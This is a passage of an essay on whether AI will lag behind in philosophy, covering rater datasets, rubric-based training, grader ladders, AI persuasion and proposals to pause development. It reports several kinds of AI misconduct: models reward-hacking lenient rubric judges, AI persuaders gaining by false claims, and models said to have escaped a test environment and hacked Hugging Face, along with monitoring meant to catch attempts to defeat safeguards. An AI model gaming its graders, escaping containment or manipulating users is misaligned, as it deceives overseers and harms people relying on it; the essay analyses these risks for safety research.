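*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* shows that the first assumption is reasonable for some arguments. Its raters judge critiques of a position, not whether the position is true. For example, even if we don't know whether utilitarianism is true, its defenders and critics can both see that an objection about infinite wellbeing is irrelevant if the utilitarian has limited her claim to finite cases.

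One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise is only about what Dahlia believes, and three raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1 for strength. Another critique is that the second premise contains a hidden "ought", because it implies that we ought to do whatever Dahlia thinks we ought to do. The same raters all gave this critique 1 for strength.

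Experts can agree about an argument without first agreeing about its subject. Claude Opus 4 did worse as a judge, rating the first critique 0.9 for strength after very little thought.

The dataset contains 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings by six people. One rater, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the critiques, and the other five contributed 512 ratings in total, so more than 400 critiques have a single rater. A model trained on these ratings would partly learn one person's taste. The raters were also judging short critiques, and it is harder to agree about a whole theory.

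High ratings are hard to interpret even when several people agree on them. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025) reports a blind test in which AI-written philosophical texts scored higher than texts by human experts for both rigour (4.4 against 3.9) and originality (3.8 against 3.6). The scores would look the same whether the AI was the better philosopher or was just better at producing the features that raters associate with rigour.

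Research on persuasion gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a persuader. Some of the persuaders were AI models, and others were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. They shifted people's answers by 8.3 points relative to a control conversation, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more.

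The AI seems to have won by making more factual claims. It made about 37 per conversation, and when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. Across all the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. Listeners barely noticed the false claims, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

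If a developer rewarded a model for reactions like these, the model would learn to make many claims whether or not they were true. The listeners were not philosophers, and nobody had asked them to grade arguments. A philosopher given an afternoon would catch more mistakes. But these listeners were discussing public policy, where somebody could have looked up the facts, whereas a rater who suspects a false premise about the moral status of digital beings has no source to check it against.

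The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later. Ratings that people give after months of reflection might therefore be less vulnerable to persuasion, but collecting them would take too long for a training run that needs many thousands of ratings.

A developer could instead limit the length of a model's essays, since a similar limit removed the AI's advantage over the debaters. But that AI was following instructions to persuade by providing information, and its developers hadn't trained it on these listeners' reactions. A model trained on raters' scores would learn whatever else raised them within the limit. This is why Dai, in his reply to Carlsmith, says that human evaluation doesn't seem safe under "superhuman optimization power". A system much better than we are at finding what raises a score will probably discover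 biases we didn't know we had.

### Rubrics that a model applies

Experts are also too slow for most training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 20,000 medical prompts and had it write 16 answers to each. A rater for the dataset of philosophical critiques needs 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. At ten minutes per answer, one expert working full time would need about 27 years to rate the answers from a single pass through the medical prompts.

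Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics instead. For each prompt, a language model turned a reference answer into a checklist of 7 to 20 criteria. A second model graded the answers of the model being trained against the checklist, and training rewarded those that scored well. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is too acidic. Its criteria include using the right formula and explaining why doctors should correct only part of the problem at first.

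The method depends on two assumptions: that somebody can write down in advance what makes an answer good, and that the judge applies those criteria correctly. Compared with a judge that simply gave each answer an overall rating, rubrics improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test. A smaller experiment compared different sources of rubrics:

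| What the AI judge used in training | Score on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|
| Its own overall impression | 23.9% |
| A comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The third row is the most relevant to philosophy, which has few reference answers that everyone accepts. Rubrics written without reference answers did worse than the best rubrics but much better than an overall impression, which supports the objection. But the model that wrote them could draw on a medical literature with many trials of which treatments work, and only 377 of the 20,166 medical prompts were about ethics.

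One-boxers and two-boxers could agree on much of a rubric for essays on Newcomb's problem. Both could require an essay, for instance, to explain why the predictor's accuracy might matter and to address the argument that a choice now can't change what is in the box. But they could not agree on a criterion for the right conclusion, so a model could meet all the criteria they shared and still recommend the wrong choice.

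Even in medicine, models have learned to exploit rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models with one AI judge and checked that judge's decisions with a panel of three stronger ones. At regular intervals, the panel reviewed the criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give credit. When the training judge was weak, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of this new credit early in the medical training and 65% by the end. The weak judge often gave credit to answers that met only half of a criterion or only hinted at something they should have stated.

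With a strong judge, the panel rejected only 15% to 21%, and the figure did not rise during training. But the strong judge was applying an incomplete rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before training on 85.8% of medical prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% of prompts. After training, the answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and far more long-winded.

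Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics they analysed went to things an answer should include, and less than 9% to mistakes it should avoid, because it is much easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could go wrong. The problem is probably worse in philosophy, where a rubric can require an essay to discuss the standard objections, but its writer can't list the flaw in an argument nobody has made yet.

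One partial remedy, proposed in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to leave out a random selection of criteria each time so that a model can't rely on a fixed template. When Motwani and colleagues tried this sort of dropout in creative writing, the model's win rate against its original version rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on one benchmark but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another.

Their own method worked better. A frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of stories, at first on a single criterion. Every 100 training steps, the method adds another criterion and gives it half the total weight. They chose 100 steps because a model that trained on one criterion for longer kept improving on it while its stories got worse overall. Models trained on a fixed rubric stopped improving within a few hundred steps, but those trained with the new method were still improving after 1,000. Three professional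 annotators preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons.

This is strong evidence for the objection. The model improved, by a standard that human readers confirmed, without human ratings, reference answers or a stronger teacher. But if most careful readers prefer a story, that is a large part of what makes it good, whereas an argument they prefer can still be unsound. The method might therefore teach models to write arguments that experts rate highly without making the models more likely to reach right answers.

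### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog proposes what he calls the escalating ladder to go beyond what human experts can judge. Philosophers first grade AIs on philosophical skill, and developers use the grades to produce AIs somewhat better than most philosophers. These AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on. The graders are supposed to reward good reasoning rather than agreement with their own views, although an absurd enough conclusion can count as evidence that the reasoning went wrong.

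The ladder works only if every generation, however advanced, can recognise philosophy that is slightly better than its own. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that this ability might run out at some point, but he would be surprised if it did so abruptly.

The ladder could also fail gradually. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of graders has a 95% chance of passing on no serious new bias, and that no later generation corrects the biases it inherits. The chance that the ladder is still free of serious bias is then about 60% after 10 generations and 36% after 20. Good graders might correct some of their predecessors' mistakes. But if something did go wrong, people could discover it in mathematics by testing any generation with a proof checker, while in philosophy they would have to rely on the graders.

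Training that uses a model's own judgement seems to work better in larger models. With Motwani and colleagues' method, the trained model's win rate against the original was 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. But the judge was always a frozen copy of the original model. No trained model judged a successor, so the experiment tested only one step of a process in which each model trains the next. On Forethought's podcast, the interviewer Fin Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as the plan requires. He and Bentham's Bulldog also discussed whether people could tell that an AI had become superhuman at philosophy.

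Bentham's Bulldog would build several ladders and trust the conclusions on which they converge. This is a sensible test, but ladders that begin with similar people may converge for that reason alone. Nearly three quarters of the decision theorists in the PhilPapers survey would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If decision theorists graded the first generation of every ladder, all the ladders might end with two-boxing AIs even if two-boxing is wrong. Starting one ladder with two-boxers and another with one-boxers would be more informative, because shared starting opinions could not easily explain why they converged.

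Bentham's Bulldog grants that rewarding philosophical skill might not lead to a single view, since an ideal follower of Kant could turn out to be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than an ideal utilitarian. He doubts this, because humans already know the answers to some questions where the opposite view is consistent. He therefore thinks that philosophical skill must include something more than consistency, and that AIs could probably acquire this too.

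### Testing rules of reasoning where answers can be checked

Carl Shulman proposes a way to get philosophical answers from AI without anyone having to judge philosophy. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles. People would find out which AI does best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to it. Because answers in those fields can be checked, an AI couldn't win just by persuading the judges. Bentham's Bulldog calls Shulman's plan arguably the most promising.

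The plan assumes that the rules of reasoning that work best on checkable questions also work best on questions that can't be checked. Suppose an AI that prefers simple principles gets 90% of the checkable questions right, and one that trusts its intuitions about cases gets 80%. We then ask both which population is better, 1 million people with excellent lives or 100 million people with lives barely worth living. The first AI applies a simple principle, that more total wellbeing is better, and chooses the larger population. The second rejects that conclusion as counterintuitive and chooses the smaller one.

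According to the plan, we should believe the first AI. But it may have won because the laws of nature are simple, which is little evidence about whether ethics is simple. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that reasoning may work differently in the two kinds of field, and that in ethics everything may depend on starting with the right intuitions. He replies that superintelligent AIs might have better intuitions than ours, since they would probably lack some human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because we can't picture it.

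The contest also can't test rules that matter only in philosophy. Two AIs might reason identically about chemistry and the weather and differ only in how much they trust the feeling that a conclusion is morally monstrous. They would get the same score, so the contest would give us no reason to prefer either.

In the discussion on Forethought's site, a reader argues that we should use careful reasoning to adjust for such differences between fields, and ask whether an AI's rules are plausible in themselves. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that performance on checkable questions isn't enough. He would also test AIs on uncheckable questions whose answers we are confident about, and might, for example, fail any AI that accepted average utilitarianism. The reader replies that people would still need a method for deciding which answers count as right, and that choosing one is also a philosophical problem.

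The proposal could still rule out some bad reasoners. If an AI says it is 90% sure of its forecasts and only 60% of them come true, we have good reason to distrust its confidence about free will. The careful AIs that remain may still disagree with each other, much as careful philosophers do. Bentham's Bulldog would combine several methods and trust them where they agree. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that it is possible to build AIs that can get the important moral questions right.

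### Why ethics has no practice questions

Carlsmith says that researchers who can't yet grade an AI's forecast about 2050 can grade its shorter-term or older forecasts instead. They can also test an argument that a powerful AI is safe by applying the same kind of argument to a weaker system, where a mistake would do less harm.

Ethics has no such stand-in. A researcher could train a model only on writing from before 1800 and see whether it comes to reject slavery, as later generations did. But this would test whether the model can predict changes in human opinion. It would be a test of ethics only if the researcher already knew that the later opinion was right. We can be confident of that about slavery, but not about the questions where we need the AI's help.

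Carlsmith thinks people can make real progress anyway. He would collect good human examples, study how models reflect and reason, and train models in related skills, including logic, legal analysis, forecasting and the sensitivity to language that literature requires. The best human judges would grade the models' philosophy, and scalable oversight would extend the grading beyond what those judges can assess alone. AIs would help with all of this work.

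Dai, who is unimpressed by scalable oversight so far, replies that it also seems to face unique difficulties in philosophy. One such difficulty might arise in debate, one of the best-known methods, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides which of them won. In a dispute about a computer program, the debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single line of code, which the judge can run. In a dispute about Newcomb's problem, they would soon narrow it to whether a rational person should care about the link between her choice and the predictor's forecast. Philosophers have argued about that for decades, and the judge has no comparable test to settle it.

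An AI assistant could still help human graders spot more mistakes. It might point out that Aunt Dahlia's first premise only reports a belief, and a grader who had missed this could reread the premise and see it for herself. But if the assistant told her that an argument for giving digital beings the vote contained no mistakes, she would have to take its word for it.

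## If there is a lag, will it close in time?

Even if nothing makes up for the lack of checks today, AI might catch up in philosophy later. Premise 5 is that the lag falls in a period of irreversible decisions, so a lag that ended before that period would do little lasting harm.

Carlsmith thinks AI will probably become capable of human-like philosophy "by default, eventually". This follows from the definition of superintelligence, so we can't use it to predict when that will happen. He adds that getting this capability early might be important, and could take deliberate work if AI needs specialised training data.

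A commenter under *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* is less worried, and argues that powerful AIs will be able to explore philosophy whenever they have a motive to. On this view, humanity will eventually get round to the "industrial production of high quality philosophy" as long as it doesn't lose its power to AIs. This is reassuring if people can postpone decisions that depend on philosophy until then.

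### What cheap thinking would speed up

Dai himself has remarked that AI could plausibly speed up philosophy much more than science and technology, because philosophers mostly just have to think, while a chemist with a good idea still has to wait for the experiment. He wasn't sure what followed from this.

A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, makes the point precisely. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

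overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

In the table below, AI makes thinking 100 times as fast. The shares are invented.

| Field | What still takes as long as before | Share of the work | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Nothing | 0% | 100 |
| Drug research | Trials | 50% | 2.0 |
| Philosophy, if AI has good judgement | Nothing | 0% | 100 |
| Philosophy, if people must judge the arguments | Judging | 50% | 2.0 |
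| Philosophy, if judging is most of the work | Judging | 90% | 1.1 |

Philosophy will advance much faster than drug research if AI has good philosophical judgement, but if people have to do the judging, it may advance no faster than drug research, or hardly speed up at all. So the lack of experiments helps only to the extent that AI's judgement is already reliable, which Dai doubts.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, normally assumes that AI will speed up philosophy less than mathematics and code but more than science and technology. He accepts Dai's point that AI won't speed up philosophy at all if it can't do philosophy properly, but he thinks AI systems have been pretty good at it so far.

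Even a lot of AI labour may not get far in philosophy without judgement. Dai describes a philosophical problem as a tree of arguments, counterarguments and further replies that grows exponentially. If each argument has three replies worth considering, the tenth level contains 3¹⁰ = 59,049 arguments. A hundred times as much labour would take us only about four levels deeper, because 3⁴ is 81. Nobody knows how deep we would have to go to solve a given problem, so much depends on choosing which branches to follow. Dai worries that AIs will choose badly, or produce more philosophy than any human can read in time, and that people will then be tempted to let the AIs draw the conclusions.

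He also thinks AI could slow philosophy down in absolute terms. If AIs are better at inventing plausible arguments and persuading people of them than at making progress, people may spend their time on bad ideas or become more attached to the ones they already had. This seems less likely than a modest speed-up, since AI can also help people find mistakes, but it could happen even if AI makes thinking much easier.

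### Could AI find a better way to train AI?

Bentham's Bulldog expects a world with advanced AI to have a huge amount of mental labour to devote to the problem. Even if nobody can yet think of a reliable way to train AI on questions whose answers cannot be checked, he thinks superintelligent AIs may well find one. But he concedes that there may be no such method, or that finding it may require the ability it is supposed to produce.

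The second difficulty is that having more AI researchers produces more training methods to choose from, but not a way to choose among them. Suppose the researchers propose a thousand new methods. To find the best one for mathematics, they can train a small model with each method, give all the models the same problems and rank them by the number of correct proofs. For philosophy, they need some other way to tell which model is best.

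The whole problem may not need to be solved at once, however. In a forum discussion from late 2024, one participant distinguished weak philosophical competence from strong. Weak competence is skill at complex questions with empirical answers that nobody can test yet. Strong competence covers every philosophical question, including what, if anything, makes moral claims true.

Researchers can train AI for weak competence by building small artificial problems whose answers they know but the AI has to work out, then keeping the training methods that work best. Weak competence is also useful for many ordinary tasks. The participant therefore expected AI to have some of it before reaching strong superintelligence, and thought this was the competence AI would need to help build safe successors, because whether a planned AI would do something that well-informed people would regard as terrible is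 ultimately an empirical question.

This is a good reason to expect part of the lag to close early. But the participant made no claim about strong competence and was still "pretty worried" about it. An AI could predict very well what people would find terrible without being able to tell whether they would be right.

### How long it took to fix hands

AI-drawn hands show that a conspicuous weakness can disappear, but that this can take years. According to a commenter on Dai's essay about hands, people could probably have noticed in late 2018 that hands were unusually hard to generate, when the first general-purpose image generator good enough to show this came out. In June 2020, the commenter and some colleagues released a set of hand images for training. Dai was still getting hands with six fingers in early 2024.

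Image generators kept drawing bad hands for more than five years, although anyone could see the problem and the remedy was fairly clear. Bad hands were probably the most common reason users had to reject or edit an image, and the commenter was surprised that developers seemed so unwilling to collect special data. AI companies now have far more money and far better models, so they might fix a similar problem sooner today. But a philosophical weakness would be harder to see and would have no such obvious remedy.

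In 2025 Dai added that generated hands had become much better but that leading models still couldn't count fingers. He showed four of them a picture with eight fingers in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered ten, and ChatGPT 4o answered twelve.

Those models are several generations old, so the example is not evidence about what current models can do. It does show that a fix can be narrower than it looks. Users had complained about how models drew hands, and developers improved that, but models still made mistakes about hands in existing pictures. Three of the models may simply have given the number of fingers that two hands usually have. A model could make the same kind of mistake in philosophy by giving the standard answer to a case that differs from the standard one in an important detail, and the answer would look normal.

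### What probabilities have people given?

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is a 60% chance that AIs that get the important moral questions right are possible in principle, but he says he doesn't know when anyone would build them. He also thinks it isn't obvious whether superintelligence would bring great philosophical ability with it.

His 60% is therefore an upper limit on the chance that such AIs arrive in time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that, if they are possible, someone builds them before the decisions that matter most. The chance that they arrive in time is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. The 50% is invented, but anyone who uses his figure to argue that the lag will close in time has to estimate that probability.

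Another participant in the late-2024 discussion gave a probability of "maybe 30 or 40%" that superintelligence will be philosophically competent without a special effort by its developers to make it so. The estimate assumed that people had already succeeded in making the AI try to do what they want. "Philosophically competent" meant roughly that the AI wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy, which is a much lower standard than finding the right answers.

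The two estimates are consistent, because one is about what is possible with any amount of effort and the other is about what will happen without a special effort. The participant also reported that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 27% chance that people would have solved AI philosophical competence five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and advised readers not to take this figure very seriously. The same caution should apply to all three numbers, because we have no record of past forecasts about AI philosophy to help us judge which forecasters to trust.

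### A shorter delay can leave the same gap

Whether AI catches up in time also depends on how fast everything else is moving. Suppose that an index measures technical progress, and that philosophy reaches each level of the index some time after technology does. Then

gap = speed of progress × delay

The numbers in this example are invented. If philosophy trails technology by 12 months and technology advances 15 points a year, philosophy is 15 points behind. If technology speeds up to 60 points a year and the delay stays at 12 months, the gap grows to 60 points. To bring it back to 15 points, the delay would have to shrink to 3 months.

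People also need time to use good advice once they have it. They have to read it, argue about it and perhaps pass a law. If that takes another 12 months, technology has moved on by the following amounts between raising a question and anyone acting on the answer:

| Speed (points a year) | Delay in philosophy | Gap (points) | Technical progress before anyone acts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 months | 15 | 30 |
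| 60 | 12 months | 60 | 120 |
| 60 | 3 months | 15 | 75 |

Philosophy is as close behind technology in the last row as in the first, but technology changes two and a half times as much before people act on philosophers' advice. Even if philosophers answered instantly, that change would still be 60 points. AI might also help people act sooner, for example by explaining the advice well, but cleverer advisers are unlikely to cut a legislature's debate from a year to three months.

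The delay may not stay constant either. If philosophy gets only part of the benefit of training on checked problems, the delay grows every year, as in the transfer ratio example.

### Would it be too late to stop?

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai asked what would happen if AIs became more competent than humans in most areas but lagged behind in philosophy, or had a distorted version of it. He thought it would then be too late to pause or stop. That seems plausible, because by then companies and governments might depend on the AIs' work and might be asking those same AIs whether it was safe to continue.

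Carlsmith would put off the hardest questions. First, people would build AIs that don't go rogue and that help with work requiring little human-like philosophy. Then they would use these AIs to prepare for sensitive decisions, such as how to govern the settlement of space. But he worries that the question of what counts as manipulation can't wait until people start relying on these AIs, because the AIs will then already be in a position to manipulate the people they work for.

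Dai later saw one narrow way out, which is that the AIs themselves might realise they are bad at philosophy and conclude that building still more powerful AI would be too dangerous. He thinks that AIs will probably lack this insight by default, but that giving it to them may be somewhat easier than making them competent at philosophy.

Dai develops the idea in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, an essay from February 2026. Like philosophy, high-level strategy gets little feedback from reality, and training AI for it also depends on human ratings. But people have a clearer idea of good strategy than of good philosophy, and AI can build up to it from smaller strategic tasks that are easier to train. AIs that were good enough at strategy could advise people to agree on a worldwide pause in using AI to build better AI, and help them arrange it. Dai prefers this to AIs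 that refuse to do such work, because a company could easily train the refusals away.

An AI might recognise that it is weak at philosophy without being able to improve. If it recommends taking one box or both in Newcomb's problem depending on the question's wording, it can notice the inconsistency without knowing which answer is right. A test for such inconsistency needs no answer key, so developers could use it in training, but it would miss an AI that was consistently wrong.

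One commenter on the essay pointed out that many people already believe building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they can't get the world to coordinate. Another feared that companies would succeed in training AIs not to assess the risks accurately. Dai himself warns that being better at strategy would help a misaligned AI take over. His solution therefore requires AIs that are trustworthy as well as strategically competent, and people who will listen to them.

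It would be safer not to depend on the lag closing in time, and Dai would rather pause AI development early. He was asked to consider that a pause would do perhaps ten times as much good later, once AI can help solve the problems that prompted it. Dai replied that there could be more than one pause, and that an early one would set a precedent and give people time to make later AIs better at philosophy. Otherwise, he said, people who pause later will have AIs that speed up mathematics, technology and the manipulation of humans much more than the fields they need help with.

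Davidson doubted that people could build philosophically competent AI from today's models. He thought a pause shortly after GPT-4's release would have achieved almost nothing useful, and that an early pause without concrete results could make a later one less likely. He suggested that slowing down might be better than stopping, since developers could keep testing solutions as problems arose. Dai granted that if people have the will for only one short pause, it is unclear when they should use it.

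Whether an early or a late pause is better depends on how good the AIs are at philosophy when the pause begins. A late pause gets more done if they are good at it, but otherwise people will have waited for help that doesn't come. So the more of premise 4 one accepts, the stronger the case for an early pause.

### Who would pay for better philosophy?

A lag will close sooner if companies have a reason to close it. According to an earlier version of *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, the direct economic incentives to automate science and technology are stronger than those to automate philosophy. OpenAI, for instance, says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to build an automated AI researcher. Such a system would help the company make its next product, and no philosophical discovery offers it a comparable return.

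A lag in philosophy might persist partly because customers can't judge the quality of moral advice, even after using it. Economists call such a product a credence good. If an AI designs a battery, by contrast, the buyer can find out how long it lasts. A company that sells moral advice earns as much from advice that merely sounds wise as from advice that is wise, and perhaps more from advice that agrees with the customer.

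The same post allowed that there could be an indirect incentive if slow progress in philosophy started to hold up science or technology. That could happen in a few cases, such as research whose results depend on a clear definition of consciousness. But companies can usually sell a product without answering the philosophical questions it raises, even though they would have to fix one that crashes. For example, a company can run a million copies of a model for years without deciding whether any of them can suffer.

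AI companies have some commercial incentive to fix weak philosophical competence, because customers will pay for good reasoning about markets, lawsuits and long-term plans, and they eventually find out how things went. The companies also hire philosophers, so they are not ignoring the subject. But the incentives mostly favour the parts of philosophy with the best feedback, where the asymmetry argument already predicts the smallest lag.

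### What made OpenAI stop

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI showed that a leading developer will sometimes pause training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had broken out of a controlled test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services.

On 18 August OpenAI announced its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It said the new security work had caused great cost and delays to its research. The extra monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output.

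This is evidence against the view that competition makes any pause impossible. It is also some evidence against Dai's fear that it will be too late to stop, though he was talking about AIs that surpass people in most fields.

But the July attack was hard to miss, because it had victims outside the company and everybody agrees that a model shouldn't break into other people's computers. OpenAI's new monitoring looks for similar things, such as data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. When it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff may be able to find out in 30 minutes whether a model has stolen a password, but not whether its argument about the moral status of digital beings is mistaken, and the monitoring would not flag such an argument anyway.

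OpenAI's second stated reason for slowing down was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability defined in the company's safety rules. This reason is more encouraging because it means a company can slow down partly in response to what a model might be able to do. A company could in principle do the same after a worrying result in philosophy.

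Any rule triggered by a lag in philosophy would need a test and a threshold that people accept. The threshold would be unusual because it would depend on whether a model is good enough at philosophy for the other things it can do. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold, by contrast, applies when a model becomes too good at something dangerous. A model could cross a threshold for lag by improving at engineering while its philosophy stayed the same.

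The pause would probably have to be longer, too. At 60 points a year, two weeks of technical progress is only about 2.3 points. If philosophy is 12 months behind, technical progress would have to stop for 12 months while philosophy kept improving at its old pace. A pause in training would also stop new models from getting better at philosophy, so people would have to make progress themselves or with existing models.

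Dai has urged philosophers to spend less time attacking the philosophical problems of AI safety directly and more time making them understandable to AI researchers and decision-makers. Dai says many of these problems don't seem visible to most people outside philosophy. A demonstration might help. If researchers showed that the same model gave two governments opposite advice about the rights of digital beings because their officials had worded the question differently, people could see that something was wrong without knowing the right answer.

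## Would a lag in philosophy make AI less safe?

People are already much better at engineering than at philosophy and have survived so far. A critic can therefore accept that AI will lag in philosophy for as long as Dai fears and still reject premise 5, that the lag is dangerous.

There are four separate arguments against the claim that a lag in philosophy would make AI less safe. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise the worst things it could do. People would notice if an AI were a bad philosopher and wouldn't hand it power. Humans can do the philosophy later, as long as they stay in charge. And people who disagree about values can bargain with each other instead of settling who is right.

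How dangerous a lag seems also depends on what we hope for. In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, one reader distinguished a pretty good future, in which our descendants live happy lives, from the best possible one. Dai was also thinking of larger stakes, such as whether we could influence universes bigger or richer than our own. He granted a significant chance that we get lucky and need little philosophy for a pretty good future, but he didn't want to rely on it. The reader concluded that we could lose a lot of value by neglecting philosophy, but not that we are doomed without it.

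### Obvious wrongs and survivable mistakes

Carlsmith worries most about AIs going rogue, which might mean killing everyone, secretly copying themselves to computers their developers don't control, or lying about their motives. The damage could be irreparable, but people don't need sophisticated philosophy to see that such behaviour is bad. For example, people objected when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face without needing a theory of property.

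Most philosophical mistakes are not catastrophic. Carlsmith thinks people make them all the time, about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, whether a remark was dishonest or whether a fetus is a person, and society still functions. Some do great harm, but they are catastrophic only if they lead us permanently down the wrong path.

He adds that doubtful cases often matter less than clear ones. Someone who values life may wonder whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive. The features that make her doubt it may also mean that the pattern has less of what she values in living things. But this reasoning is risky for digital beings, because we are unsure whether they can suffer due to our own ignorance about consciousness, which wouldn't make any pain they feel milder.

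An AI's concepts don't have to match ours exactly for it to be safe. Two people who disagree about white lies can both refuse to falsify accounts, and an AI with an idea of honesty slightly different from ours might also be honest wherever it matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, argued that even an AI built to maximise paperclips would end up making borderline objects that it counts as paperclips but we don't. Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand as much pressure as the AI puts on it. An AI that avoids lying while it does other work puts less pressure on its idea of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as possible.

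Finally, an AI that isn't sure what to do can often ask a person.

All this is convincing about rogue behaviour, but mistakes that humanity survives can still add up. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano told Filan (2021) in a podcast interview that the risk of failing to align AI (make it try to do what we want) makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He added that humanity can't take many 20% losses before it has no potential left. If each philosophical mistake permanently destroys 5% of the remaining value, 20 mistakes leave about 36% of the original value (0.95²⁰). But people may lose almost nothing if they correct each mistake within a few years.

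So it matters which mistakes people can correct. In the comments on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, a reader asked Dai why bad philosophy is more urgent than economic policies that look good but are bad. He answered that we can probably recover from bad economic policies. If a tariff raises prices, a later government can repeal it. But if governments let companies keep any star system they reach first, a later government that considers this unjust may be unable to catch the ships that have already left.

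### An adviser that knows what you will say

Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation. He thinks systematic manipulation of people by AIs could be an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Direct brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but we understand much less about milder kinds of influence, such as emotional rhetoric. A very capable AI could also predict and control people's reactions far better than parents can with their children or advertisers with their customers.

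Suppose Maria asks such an AI whether to have a risky operation. She will have it if the AI begins by telling her that 90 out of 100 patients survive, but not if it begins by telling her that 10 out of 100 die, though both statements are true. A surgeon who couldn't foresee her reaction might use either one without thinking about it, but the AI can foresee it, so by choosing the wording it also chooses whether she has the operation.

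The AI could ask Maria which wording she prefers, but it can predict that her preference depends on how it asks. It could give her both, but then she will go along with whichever comes last. It could toss a coin, but then chance would determine whether she has surgery. It could choose the wording that leads to the better outcome for her, but many people would call that manipulation, even if the AI meant well. Or it could choose the wording she would approve of after careful thought. For that it would need to answer the question it started with, namely which influences on her count as careful thought and which are just more persuasion.

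An AI's choice of wording matters more when it advises many people. Suppose a million voters ask the same model about a referendum. If it uses one accurate wording, 52% of them will vote yes, and if it uses another, 48% will. If the model always uses the same wording, its choice decides the referendum. If it picks one of the two at random for each voter, the vote will be nearly even. But somebody still has to decide which wordings to include, and adding another that favours a yes vote would tip the result again.

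In other cases, there may simply be no time to ask.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay called a world in which this is a real problem "absurdly dangerous". That danger is a good reason not to build such an adviser. But a weaker version of the problem already exists, because AI has persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters could.

Dai fears that companies will optimise AIs for persuasion and that people won't know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments. He writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that a defence may require solving metaphilosophy, which means understanding what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good. He thinks this may take at least several decades, judging by the progress of similar fields such as the philosophy of mathematics.

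Some defences could come sooner. People could consult rival AIs, or a government could forbid advisers to tailor their wording to individuals. Both measures would help against a company that wants to sell something. But the more persuasive of two rival AIs may not be the one that is right, and a good law would have to distinguish manipulation from harmless tailoring, such as a teacher explaining fractions differently to each pupil.

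### Decisions that can't wait

Dai often imagines an AI that is aligned in every other respect but has to make important decisions very quickly, such as which alliances to form, how to respond to threats, whether to modify itself and how to treat other AIs. Its user may also ask for something that is harmful by the user's own real values. The AI can't simply ask the user, who may be no better at philosophy than it is, and it can't necessarily predict what the user would conclude after thinking for a very long time. If it gets such decisions wrong, it could lose most of the future's value without going rogue.

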